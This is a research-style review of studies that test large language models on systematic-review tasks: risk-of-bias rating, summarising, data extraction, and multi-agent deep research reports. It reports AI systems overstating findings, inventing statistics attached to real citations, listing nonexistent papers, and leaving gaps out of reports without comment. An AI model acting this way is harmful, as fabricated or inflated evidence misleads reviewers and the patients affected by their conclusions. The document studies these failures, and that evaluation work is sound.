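Appraisal is harder to test because experts often disagree about it. Reviewers using RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool for randomised trials, rate five possible sources of bias, such as missing data, and then the trial overall. Each rating is "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk".

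In February 2024, Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues had Claude 2 rate the risk of bias in 100 trials and compared its ratings with those in published Cochrane reviews (*Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, 2025). The overall ratings matched for 41% of the trials. Cohen's kappa was 0.22, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Using other prompts or the newer Claude 3 made no substantial difference. These models are now long out of date, but the dispute about the test still matters for newer models.

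In a published letter, a reader objected that the human ratings used as the standard were unreliable. The reader cited a study in which experienced reviewers using RoB 2 agreed with one another at a kappa of only 0.16, so a low score for Claude might partly reflect noise in the human ratings. The reader suggested using the consensus of an expert panel instead. The team replied that they had already discussed this limitation in their paper, that a panel would take much more time and money, and that Cochrane's ratings were the best feasible standard.

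Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, took 50 trials from 50 published meta-analyses and had both o3 and their own panel rate each trial's risk of bias. Neither o3 nor the panel saw the original ratings. The o3 assessments date from April and May 2025.

| Overall rating | Same rating | Kappa | Gwet's AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
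| Original reviewers and panel | 54% | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| o3 and panel | 46% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| o3 and original reviewers | 36% | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The letter was right that human ratings are a noisy standard, since two groups of people agreed on barely half of the trials. But o3 agreed with each group even less, so human inconsistency doesn't explain all of its shortfall.

The model also rated more trials as high risk (34%) than the panel (22%) or the original reviewers (12%) did. Yet it missed six of the 11 trials that the panel had rated high risk, and gave that rating to 12 of the other 39. Reviewers who relied on these ratings could have too little confidence in some sound trials and too much in some weak ones.

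Earlier results looked better. *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2024) tested two models on 30 trials and found an accuracy above 84.5%. Gandhi and colleagues note that such results came from simpler checklists, which mostly require checking whether an article states something explicitly, whereas RoB 2 requires more judgement.

### How two statistics can rate the same agreement differently

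The last column of the table above is Gwet's AC2, an alternative to kappa. Both statistics correct for lucky agreement with the same formula:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance-corrected measures of agreement differ in how they estimate the agreement expected by chance. For example, Gandhi and colleagues published ratings of bias from departures from the planned treatment in 50 trials. The original reviewers and o3 gave the same rating to 27 trials and were one step apart on 17. If each of those 17 counts as half an agreement, the observed agreement is 35.5/50, or 0.71.

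Kappa adjusts for chance agreement, which depends on how often each rater uses each rating. The reviewers rated 41 trials as low risk, and o3 rated 33 as low risk. Two raters assigning ratings at random in the same proportions would have an expected agreement of 0.736. The observed agreement was 0.71, so kappa is (0.71 − 0.736)/(1 − 0.736), or −0.10. By this measure, o3 and the reviewers agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

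AC2 is based on the assumption that raters agree by chance less often when most ratings fall into one category. For the same ratings, its estimate of chance agreement is 0.343, which gives an AC2 of (0.71 − 0.343)/(1 − 0.343), or 0.56.

Gandhi and colleagues used AC2 because kappa can make agreement look far too low when nearly every trial gets the same rating. But AC2 can make agreement look too high in the same situation. A program that rated all 50 trials as low risk on this question would score 0.85 on AC2 and 0 on kappa, although it would never identify a biased trial. Readers therefore need the counts for each rating, as well as the statistic, to judge whether a model can spot bias.

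The choice of statistic also matters for Claude 2. *Claude 2 for RoB 2 assessment*, the supplement to Eisele-Metzger and Lieberum's paper, reports a Matthews coefficient of only 0.04 for the same overall ratings that had a kappa of 0.22.

### Study designs and retractions

Before rating a trial, a reviewer has to recognise what kind of study it is. In the screening test of five reviews, models failed to do this in a few cases. One record described a hernia experiment on rodents, but the review covered only humans. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 accepted it, Llama on the grounds that it might offer insights relevant to people, while Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected it. Llama also failed to recognise some emulated trials from their statistical methods. These cases show that a model can describe a design correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, but they don't establish how often newer models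 do this.

A model that reads only an article's original PDF can't detect a later retraction. The tests of Claude 2 and o3 did not measure whether the models detected retractions. A review team can check for them by looking up every included study in a database of retractions.

### How far to trust the tests

Many of these evaluations are hard to repeat because they leave out important details. *Large language models for systematic reviews*, published by Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues in June 2026, assessed 229 studies that had tested LLMs on 440 review tasks, such as screening and data extraction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the studies averaged 0.52 for completeness of reporting overall, but only 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for information about the study protocol.

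The most common omission is a statement that the researchers locked the test set before they started improving the prompt. Lai and colleagues found no such statement for 99.8% of the tasks, or all but one. Without this safeguard, researchers can adjust a prompt after seeing its results on the test data, which makes the final score too high. Some teams may have locked the test set without reporting it, but readers can't tell.

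The effect could be large in screening, where there are few eligible studies. Suppose a team tries ten prompts, each with a true recall of 90%, on a review with 20 eligible studies. If the prompts' errors are independent, there is a 73% chance that at least one prompt will find all 20. The team could then report 100% recall for a prompt that will miss one study in ten in the next review. Prompts for the same model tend to share errors, which would reduce the exaggeration but not remove it.

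A model may also have been trained on the published review, which contains the correct answers. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues tried to limit this risk by describing the RoB 2 procedure to Claude without naming the tool. Testing a model during a new review avoids the problem. Madeyski and colleagues examined 29 screening papers and found that nine tested models this way. Among the papers that relied on finished reviews, only one reported using data published after the model's release.

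## Tests of AI at summarising papers and extracting data

Once a team has selected its studies, a model can summarise each one or extract its data into a table. The summaries tend to state findings more broadly than the papers do, and most of the errors in the tables are omissions.

### How summaries broaden a finding

The main evidence on summaries is Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of the summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 were of full medical articles. They tested the six newest models in March 2025, so all ten are now old.

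The coders looked for three kinds of shift. A trial might report that "60% of the participants, who were over 65 and had insomnia, slept longer after a walking programme".

| Shift | The finding after the shift |
|---|---|
| Past tense to present tense | 60% of people over 65 with insomnia sleep longer after a walking programme |
| Quantified claim to generic claim | People over 65 with insomnia sleep longer after a walking programme |
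| Finding to recommendation | People over 65 with insomnia should join a walking programme |

A generic claim is a statement about a whole category without a quantifier, so it could mean some, most or all of its members. A summary counted as an overgeneralisation if it contained at least one of the three broader kinds of claim and the original contained none.

Peters and Chin-Yee ran all ten models on the same 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad conclusion:

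| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion (of 100), plain request | Same, when asked to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Llama 3.3 had the highest rate of overgeneralisation in the study, 73%, when asked to avoid inaccuracies. Even this understates how often it overgeneralised when it could, because 20 of the abstracts were already broad, and it overgeneralised 73 of the other 80 (91%).

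Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to draw broad conclusions. Across all the abstracts, it raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose overgeneralisations fell from 14 to 8. Setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

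Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude or older models for summaries, because Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. But Claude's figure rose from 19 to 40 between version 2 and version 3.7, and with 100 summaries per model the test could easily miss a moderate difference. Summaries from Llama and GPT models also became broader over time, except those from ChatGPT-4.5. Some of this may reflect different settings, since most of the newer models ran through their chat websites and the older ones through a programming interface. Settings can't explain the rise for Llama, because its interface and temperature stayed the same.

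Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of 100 articles with expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries, but the difference in percentages is less stark. If 40% of the human summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, about 76% of the AI summaries would have. The comparison also left out Claude, and four of its six sets of AI summaries came from versions of GPT-4.

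Experts writing for other experts are a demanding comparison group. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* rated AI summaries of cancer research as 88.9% faithful to their sources, and plain-language summaries written by experts as 61.6% faithful. The human summaries came from a different dataset, so the gap may partly reflect the papers or the style of summary. Even so, we can't conclude that people in general summarise more faithfully than AI.

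### Do newer models still do it?

The closest tests on 2026 models find overstatement, though they don't repeat this experiment. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined the main conclusions in reports by seven AI research systems. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support, and another searched them for exceptions and contrary results. An AI judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5, where 3 or more meant a material overstatement.

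On one set of research questions, the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates are rough, because a person who scored a sample of claims agreed with only 62% of the judge's verdicts of material overstatement. Claude's early lead in faithfulness doesn't seem to carry over to this task, in which a model must combine many sources rather than condense one.

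The systems also opened few of the documents they cited. Luna opened 19% and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on extracts in the search results. This is worrying because *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, the model it tested rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section, where authors tend to put their reservations.

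In a test from November 2026, Zyskind (*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, 2026) asked models, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions taken from newly accepted papers. The models often claimed that an earlier paper had answered nearly all of a question. Of 43 such claims, 34 were wrong because the earlier paper differed from the question in several important ways. When asked to check each paper separately, the models rejected 31 of those 34 claims.

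A model can interpret a paper correctly and still overstate its findings in an answer. When forced to choose yes or no, Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers made this clear. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had a larger gap between their yes-or-no judgements and their ordinary answers. A reviewer who relied on the ordinary answers could think the literature is more complete than it is.

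### When a broader summary is an error

Peters and Chin-Yee judged the summaries against the original wording and didn't assess whether the broader claims were justified. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that this treats ordinary interpretation as a mistake. Abstracts in leading medical journals are deliberately cautious, but readers expect a summary to explain what a result means, as authors do in their discussion sections. Grawitch also tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The summaries did not reliably broaden the article's claims, but a single article is weak evidence.

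The published counts partly support this objection. For the four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that moved from past to present tense, whatever the prompt. This is unsurprising, because generic claims and recommendations are normally in the present tense too. The overall rate is therefore largely a count of changes in tense, and many of these are harmless. For example, few reviewers would be misled when ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that caffeinated coffee "does not significantly increase" a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, where the abstract reported that it "did not result in" significantly more of them.

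Llama 3.3's summary of a diabetes trial is a more serious case. The authors concluded that two doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary described the drug as an "effective and safe treatment option", which omits the time limit and adds a claim about safety. The objection is also weaker for full articles, which usually include a discussion section. The odds of a broad conclusion were still 6.7 times as high in the AI summaries as in the articles.

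The harm a broad summary does depends partly on who reads it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 432 people and to two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They worded each conclusion as a generic claim, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". The participants rated how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people".

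| Reader | Rating of generic claims, compared with laypeople |
|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | 0.48 points narrower |
| Psychologists | 0.32 points narrower |
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.25 points broader |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.53 points broader |

A scientist may therefore mean something narrower by "statins reduce heart attacks" than a lay reader or a model would infer. If one model summarises the papers and another writes the synthesis, the claim could become broader at both steps. This is only a plausible risk, because a rating in a survey doesn't show how a model would use the claim in a review.

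Peters and colleagues also asked people and AI models how best to report a significant result with a medium-sized effect. Of the human participants, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the unqualified generic claim. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic claim 52% of the time, while DeepSeek's choices mostly matched those of the human participants.

Leaving out a study's population, dose or follow-up period matters more to someone writing a review than using a present-tense verb, because those details determine which studies belong together and to whom the conclusion applies. In *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, Spitale and Germani (2026) argue that the test of a summary is whether readers can recover the context it removed. By that test, a short summary that links to the relevant passage can be better than a longer one without a link.

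### What goes missing from data tables

There is less room for this kind of dispute in data extraction, because a sample size or an average is usually right or wrong. Four studies have compared AI extraction with data that people extracted:

- Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini 58 trial reports from six medical meta-analyses.
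- Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 36 sepsis studies in mid-2024.
- Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, used the review platform Nested Knowledge on studies of the economic burden of pancreatic cancer.
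- Cox, Osorio Mosquera and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, had o3-mini extract 23 items from each of 33 studies of long COVID.

The first three report separate results for different types of data:

| Study | Descriptive data | Results and other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, share of items found | 52–84% | 21–76% |
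| Oami and colleagues, share without error | 82–92% | 28–81% |
| Wang-Silvanto and colleagues, share correct | Study characteristics 63%, patient characteristics 67% | Healthcare use 84%, costs 66% |

The ranges in the first two rows cover different models, and the range in the first row also covers different prompts. Both studies suggest that results are harder to extract than descriptions, but some of the gap Oami and colleagues found comes from their stricter scoring of results. They counted a description as free of error if about 80% of its information was right, but an outcome only if there was no problem with its numbers.

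The pattern was less clear in the health-economics study. Mean accuracy was 72.9%, and costs had the most wrong values (25.4%). But study characteristics had the lowest accuracy, and healthcare use, which is also largely numerical, had the highest. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) helps explain why descriptions can be difficult. In data from a review of 536 COVID-19 models, AI did better on fields with a single answer than on fields that allowed several, such as a model's assumptions and limitations. Those fields require more interpretation, and the human answers may also be less certain.

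Missing data was the most common error in three of the four studies. Li and colleagues classed 87.8% of errors as missing data and 10.3% as wrong values. Oami and colleagues also found that most errors in outcomes were missing data, and that invented values were uncommon. Wang-Silvanto and colleagues, however, found more wrong values (13.4%) than missing ones (7.9%), and no invented values.

Cox and colleagues attributed about half of the errors (83 of 164) to omission. Their error categories add up to 199 because one error could belong to several. The 164 errors also include mistakes in screening and risk-of-bias assessment. Only 61 arose in data extraction, out of 759 extracted values, which matches the reported accuracy of 92%. Fourteen of the 61 concerned the time between infection and taking part in the study, which papers reported in many ways, such as "days after infection sampled"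 or "time after exposure".

People also leave data out. The meta-analyses that Pollo and colleagues rechecked omitted an average of 16% of the relevant effect sizes. In Li and colleagues' test, the best combination of model and prompt missed 24% of the statistical items, and the worst missed 79%. The measures differ, but those models, all from early 2025 or before, probably still missed more than people do. A reviewer can at least notice the blank left by a missing value, unless the software drops every incomplete trial without warning.

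### Why numbers are harder to extract

A paper usually states its design in a sentence, often in standard wording, but a result is useful only if the model also connects it with the right group, outcome, time point and unit. *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (2026) treats these connections as the reason meta-analysis is such a demanding test. In a table, the model has to work them out from the row and column headings and sometimes a footnote. A graph may show the value only as the height of a bar, so the model has to estimate it.

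A pooled estimate also needs several numbers from each trial. *AutoForest* (2026) describes a program that extracts data and draws the standard chart of a meta-analysis. For an outcome such as minutes of sleep, the paper lists the average, the standard deviation and the number of people for each of two groups, which makes six values. If a model extracts each value with 90% accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets all six right for only 53% of trials.

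The standard deviation is especially easy to get wrong because papers often report the standard error instead. Suppose that each of the ten walking trials had 50 people per group and that the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ, was 50 minutes. The standard error, which measures how precise a group's average is, equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size, so here it is 50/√50, or 7.1 minutes. The difference between two such groups' averages has a standard error of √(7.1² + 7.1²), or 10 minutes, as in the original example.

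Now suppose the trial with a gain of 26 minutes reports standard errors beside its averages, and the model copies 7.1 into the column for standard deviations. The software divides by √50 again and gets a standard error of 1 minute for each average. It then calculates the standard error of the difference as √(1² + 1²), or 1.4 minutes, instead of 10. A meta-analysis normally weights each trial by one over its squared standard error, so this trial's weight rises from 1/100 to 1/2, while the others stay at 1/100.

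| Data and method | Weight of the trial | Pooled gain in minutes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct data | 10% | 8.0 (1.8 to 14.2) |
| Error, fixed-effect method | 85% | 22.9 (20.4 to 25.5) |
| Error, random-effects method | 16% | 9.2 (−0.1 to 18.4) |

The fixed-effect method assumes that all the trials measure the same true effect, so the seemingly precise trial dominates the pooled estimate. The guideline panel, which wanted a gain of at least 10 minutes, would now recommend the programme with great confidence. The random-effects method (here the common DerSimonian–Laird version) allows the true effect to vary between trials, which makes their weights more equal. But the error makes the trials' results appear inconsistent, so the interval widens to include zero and the evidence looks inconclusive. If the same error had affected the trial with a loss of 2 minutes, the fixed-effect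 estimate would have been −0.3.

Comparing the standard deviations across trials would catch this error, since 7.1 looks odd beside nine others of about 50. Checking that the number appears in the paper would miss it, because the paper does print 7.1.

### What better prompts can fix

Telling a model which outcomes to extract helps more than asking it to review its own answers. When Li and colleagues named the outcomes that each meta-analysis needed, recall (the share of items found) for statistical data rose from 45% to 76% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 39% to 70% with Grok-3. Asking the models to review their answers raised recall by less than 2 percentage points on average across all types of data.

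Self-review could also increase errors. In the first of Oami and colleagues' three sessions, ChatGPT-4o's errors among 208 outcome values rose from 77 to 91 after self-review and Claude 3 Sonnet's rose from 31 to 47, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from about 140 to 80. Answers to the same prompts also varied between sessions, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

For research reports, instructions worked best when the model also had the full sources. Singha Roy and colleagues told two models to match the strength of their claims to the evidence, gave them the full text of the documents they had cited, or did both:

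| Condition | Overstated conclusions, GPT-5.6 Luna | Overstated conclusions, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

The reports written with both precautions were longer than the originals and contained only slightly fewer conclusions, so the improvement did not come from saying much less. A quarter of Sonnet 5's conclusions were still overstated. A team can take the same precautions with little effort by supplying whole papers and naming the populations, outcomes and time points that the summary must keep.

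## Tests of the whole workflow, from question to conclusion

Tests of single stages give the model clean input, but in a real review, the model that writes the synthesis works from the results of the search, screening and note-taking, including any errors. Researchers have studied this in two ways. Some record everything an AI system does and trace faulty sentences in its report back to their origin. Others have AI redo a published human-written review and compare the results.

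### Tracing a faulty sentence to its origin

A deep research system usually divides its work among several AI agents. A searcher collects web pages and shortens them, a researcher writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator directs the others and assembles the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone, in which each player can garble the message. It examines the three highest-ranked open-source systems on the DeepResearch Bench test in May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

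Their method checks each sentence only against the text that its agent received. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, first looks for passages in that text that support the sentence. It then sets aside any passages without a citation and checks whether the rest are still enough. Finally, it compares the citations on the sentence with those on the passages. A sentence can fail in four ways, illustrated here with an orchestrator that writes about the walking trials:

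| Error | What the orchestrator received | What it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Walking adds 8 minutes of sleep (cites trial A) | Walking adds 8 minutes of sleep and improves mood (cites trial A) |
| Uncited input reliance | Walking adds 8 minutes of sleep (no citation) | Walking adds 8 minutes of sleep (cites trial A) |
| Uncited output | Walking adds 8 minutes of sleep (cites trial A) | Walking adds 8 minutes of sleep (no citation) |
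| Insufficient citations | Walking adds 8 minutes of sleep (cites trial A), and the gain lasts a year (cites trial B) | Walking adds 8 minutes of sleep, and the gain lasts a year (cites trial A) |

"Hallucination" here includes sentences that the input only partly supports, and even some that are true. In one case, the cited web page discussed some of the disputed details, but the orchestrator had never received them.

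To test the judge, Hirsch and colleagues had graduate students label 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two students labelled each sentence, and a third settled any disagreement. The judge's labels matched the students' final labels 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. The kappa between the students was 0.71 before their disagreements were settled. Agreement between the judge and the students was therefore nearly as high as agreement among the students, but the error rates below are approximate because about a quarter of the judge's labels differed from the students'.

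### One document or several

Hirsch and colleagues ran each system on 20 research questions and sampled up to ten sentences per agent from each run. The share of faulty sentences depended heavily on the agent's job:

| Job | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract passages from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarise one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarise all the results of one query | 62.0% | – | – |
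| Write notes from several sources | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft the report | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assemble the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that handled one page at a time made few mistakes, but those that merged several pages often made errors in at least half of their sentences. AI-Q's search tool combined only the top three results of each query, yet 62% of the sentences in its summaries were faulty.

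The scoring explains part of this gap. A summary of a single page automatically cites that page, so it can hardly contain a citation error. But the gap is still large when only hallucinations are counted. They made up 92% of the mistakes by MS-Agent's researcher, so about 43% of its sentences contained something its input did not support. In the same system's single-page summaries, only one of 110 sentences had an error of any kind.

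Differences in model strength don't explain the gap either. MS-Agent used GPT-5 nano, its weakest model, for single-page summaries and GPT-5 mini for notes. TrajectoryKit used one small model, gpt-oss-20b, for every job, and its error rate still rose from 14.9% for single pages to 50% for notes and 92.5% for final reports. Model strength does seem to matter when the job is the same, since GPT-5 nano's single-page summaries were far better than gpt-oss-20b's.

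This supports the traditional practice of extracting data from each paper separately. It also suggests that a team with time for only one checkpoint should put it just after the system merges its sources.

### Why the orchestrator gets most of the blame

An agent's mistakes affect readers only if they reach the report. Hirsch and colleagues therefore also started from the finished reports, picked out the claims that the cited sources didn't support, and traced them back through the agents.

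| Finished reports | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the cited sources support (citation recall) | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Errors traced to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Errors that were hallucinations | 31% | 11% | 95% |
| Rough share of claims with a hallucination | 13% | 8% | 88% |

The last row is the share of unsupported claims multiplied by the share of errors that were hallucinations. It gives only a rough estimate of how much each system invented, because one claim can contain several errors. AI-Q cited its sources best, but MS-Agent seems to have invented less. Many of MS-Agent's failures were clerical, such as citations that pointed to the system's internal notes, which readers can't open.

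Unlike a hallucination, which can change a review's conclusion, a missing citation only makes a claim harder to check, and a tool that repairs citations could often restore the citation. Low citation recall is therefore a warning about a report, but it doesn't measure how distorted the report's conclusions are.

General quality scores are an even poorer guide. TrajectoryKit's typical failure was to make up a precise statistic and cite a real source that didn't contain it, but its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on the benchmark's quality measure.

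The tracing attributed 84.7% of AI-Q's errors to its orchestrator, even though its researcher had a much higher error rate. One reason is that not everything in the researcher's notes reaches the final report. Another is that the tracing starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first agent that fails the test. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the tracing attributes the error to the orchestrator and never checks the researcher. The 15% of errors traced to AI-Q's earlier agents is therefore a minimum.

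Some fabricated claims passed through every later stage intact. In one AI-Q run, the search tool's summary included a claim that the US Space Force had committed to adding tracking data to shared databases, although none of the retrieved pages mentioned such a commitment. The researcher agent repeated the claim and attached links to real articles. The orchestrator then summarised the researcher agent's note correctly and kept the links. In another run, the researcher agent invented the commands for a cloud-computing procedure, and the orchestrator condensed them into a vaguer sentence that hid the problem.

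Someone who compared these reports with the researcher's notes would find nothing wrong, so a checkpoint has to include a check against the original page. The multiplication argument holds only if later stages don't correct earlier errors, and in these runs they didn't.

### What two simple changes gained

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q separately, using 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with passages taken directly from the pages the notes cited. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions, telling it not to use uncited information.

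| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% (± 3.9) | 87.6% (± 3.0) |
| Passages instead of notes | 69.7% (± 4.1) | 94.1% (± 2.0) |
| Added instruction | 69.6% (± 3.2) | 91.0% (± 2.3) |

Both changes raised recall by about 5 percentage points without lowering the quality score. However, these gains could easily be due to chance. The numbers after the ± signs are standard errors, and if the runs were independent, the standard error of each gain would be 5 to 6 points. All versions answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might give a firmer result.

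The instruction clearly changed the orchestrator's behaviour, but not always for the better. Claims with no citation fell from 48% to 13% of its errors, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so other kinds of citation error must have grown from 22% to 47%. Some claims that once had no citation may now have one that doesn't fully support them, which is arguably worse for a reader who trusts the citation without checking it.

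### One-sided answers and forgotten instructions

Other deep research systems have similar problems. Rasheed and colleagues cite an audit called DeepTRACE, in which citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. The systems also tended to give one-sided and overconfident answers to disputed questions. Singha Roy and colleagues' test showed that more recent commercial systems still vary widely in how often they overstate their conclusions.

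Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, looked for the causes of such failures in the complete logs of two open-source systems. GPT-5 judged 100 runs of each, and one run could have several problems:

| Runs (of 100) | Open Deep Research, using GPT-5 | Step Deep Research, using Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored conflicting sources or relied too much on one | 10 | 23 |
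| Filled gaps in the evidence with unsupported content | 25 | 80 |
| Drifted away from the request | 51 | 7 |
| No such error | 44 | 13 |

When sources conflicted, the agents tended to rely on those they came across early or those that were most prominent, without checking them against the others. This fits the experiment on invented worlds, in which the order of the evidence affected agents' answers. Relying on sources this way would make a review one-sided even if the search had found both sides.

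As an agent gathers more text, it can drift from the original request and lose track of limits on the review's scope, such as "people over 65". But the drift category also includes failures to follow formatting instructions, so not all of the 51 runs would have led to a distorted conclusion.

### Gaps that nobody reports

A report may lack evidence because the system never found it, or because the system found a paper but couldn't open it. In the second case, the system could have told the user. Yu and colleagues also logged the steps of another open-source agent, MiroThinker-30B, on 403 search tasks. Websites blocked it as a suspected bot in 1,127 of 19,574 steps, or about one in 17.

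Agents can also stop searching too soon. On the same tasks, GPT-5-mini stopped before it had enough evidence 174 times (43%), while MiroThinker did so 18 times. Yu and colleagues note that early stopping is common when a task requires an exhaustive search, as a systematic review does.

Such gaps are much easier to fix if the system reports them. In the walking example, suppose that a system finds all ten trials but can't open the one with a gain of 26 minutes because it is behind a paywall. If the report lists that trial as unavailable, somebody can fix the gap in an hour by requesting the trial from a library, and the review ends with a gain of 8.0 minutes and clear evidence of a benefit. If the report leaves the trial out without comment, readers see nine trials, a gain of 6.0 minutes and an interval that includes zero, and they would have to repeat the search to find the problem.

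An agent may also fill the gap with false information. In *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, Sollini, Pini and colleagues asked several models in February 2025 to find studies in PubMed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 replied that it had no access to the database and did not attempt the task. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking eventually listed 30 papers that didn't exist and none of the right ones. Claude's response was much safer, even though it gave the user no papers.

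### Redoing twelve Cochrane reviews

The most ambitious attempt to redo published reviews used otto-SR, a system that screens papers, extracts data and rates the risk of bias. Christian Cao of the University of Toronto leads the project. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, the system used GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for data extraction, and its developers had not released it publicly as of 2026. So outsiders can't easily repeat the tests.

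*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes four phases:

| Phase | Material | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | Recall 96.7%, specificity 97.9% | Recall 81.7%, specificity 98.1% |
| Data extraction | 4,495 data points from 7 reviews | 93.1% correct | 79.7% correct |
| Risk of bias | 345 studies from 12 reviews | AC2 of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.74 on three rating tools | No comparison |
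| Redoing reviews | 12 Cochrane reviews, 146,276 records | 114 eligible studies | 64 eligible studies (original reviews) |

The graduate-level researchers who did the screening and extraction performed rather badly. Their recall was 81.7%, compared with 86.6% for single online volunteers and 97.5% for pairs of volunteers in the study by Gartlehner and colleagues. The pairs' recall was about the same as otto-SR's 96.7%. The comparison is loose, because the volunteers judged only abstracts and the pairs let through many more irrelevant papers.

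The human extractors in the otto-SR test also did somewhat worse than usual, getting 20% of the data items wrong. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites methodological studies that found errors in about 15% of the data items in systematic reviews. Otto-SR's error rate of 7% would still be less than half of that.

Agreement on risk of bias is surprisingly high for otto-SR, which scored an AC2 of 0.98 with RoB 2. For overall ratings with the same tool, o3 and the expert panel assembled by Gandhi and colleagues reached only 0.33. One possible reason is that the reference standards differed. Gandhi and colleagues compared o3 with raters who had worked independently, while the otto-SR team first had people adjudicate the original ratings without knowing where they came from. Adjudication can remove human mistakes, but if adjudicators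 look only at the disagreements, any mistake that the AI shares with the original review still counts as correct. The gap may also arise because AC2 tends to run high when nearly all studies get the same rating.

Even in the last phase, otto-SR did not carry out the whole workflow. It doesn't choose the question or design the search, and searching is the stage where AI has done worst.

### AI with two people behind it

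The 12 redone reviews are the part of the study most relevant to this report's question, because the team compared conclusions as well as decisions. In the new meta-analyses, the result became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one.

Two people reviewed every discrepancy, and the team verified otto-SR's screening and extraction before relying on the new results. They could therefore have removed an ineligible trial or corrected a misread number before it affected the published comparison. The three changes show what AI can do when people check its disagreements with an earlier review, but we can't tell from them what otto-SR would have concluded alone.

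A team starting a new review can't use this checkpoint because it has no earlier review to compare its results with. The team could have a person or a second model do the work independently and then examine the differences, but that would save less time.

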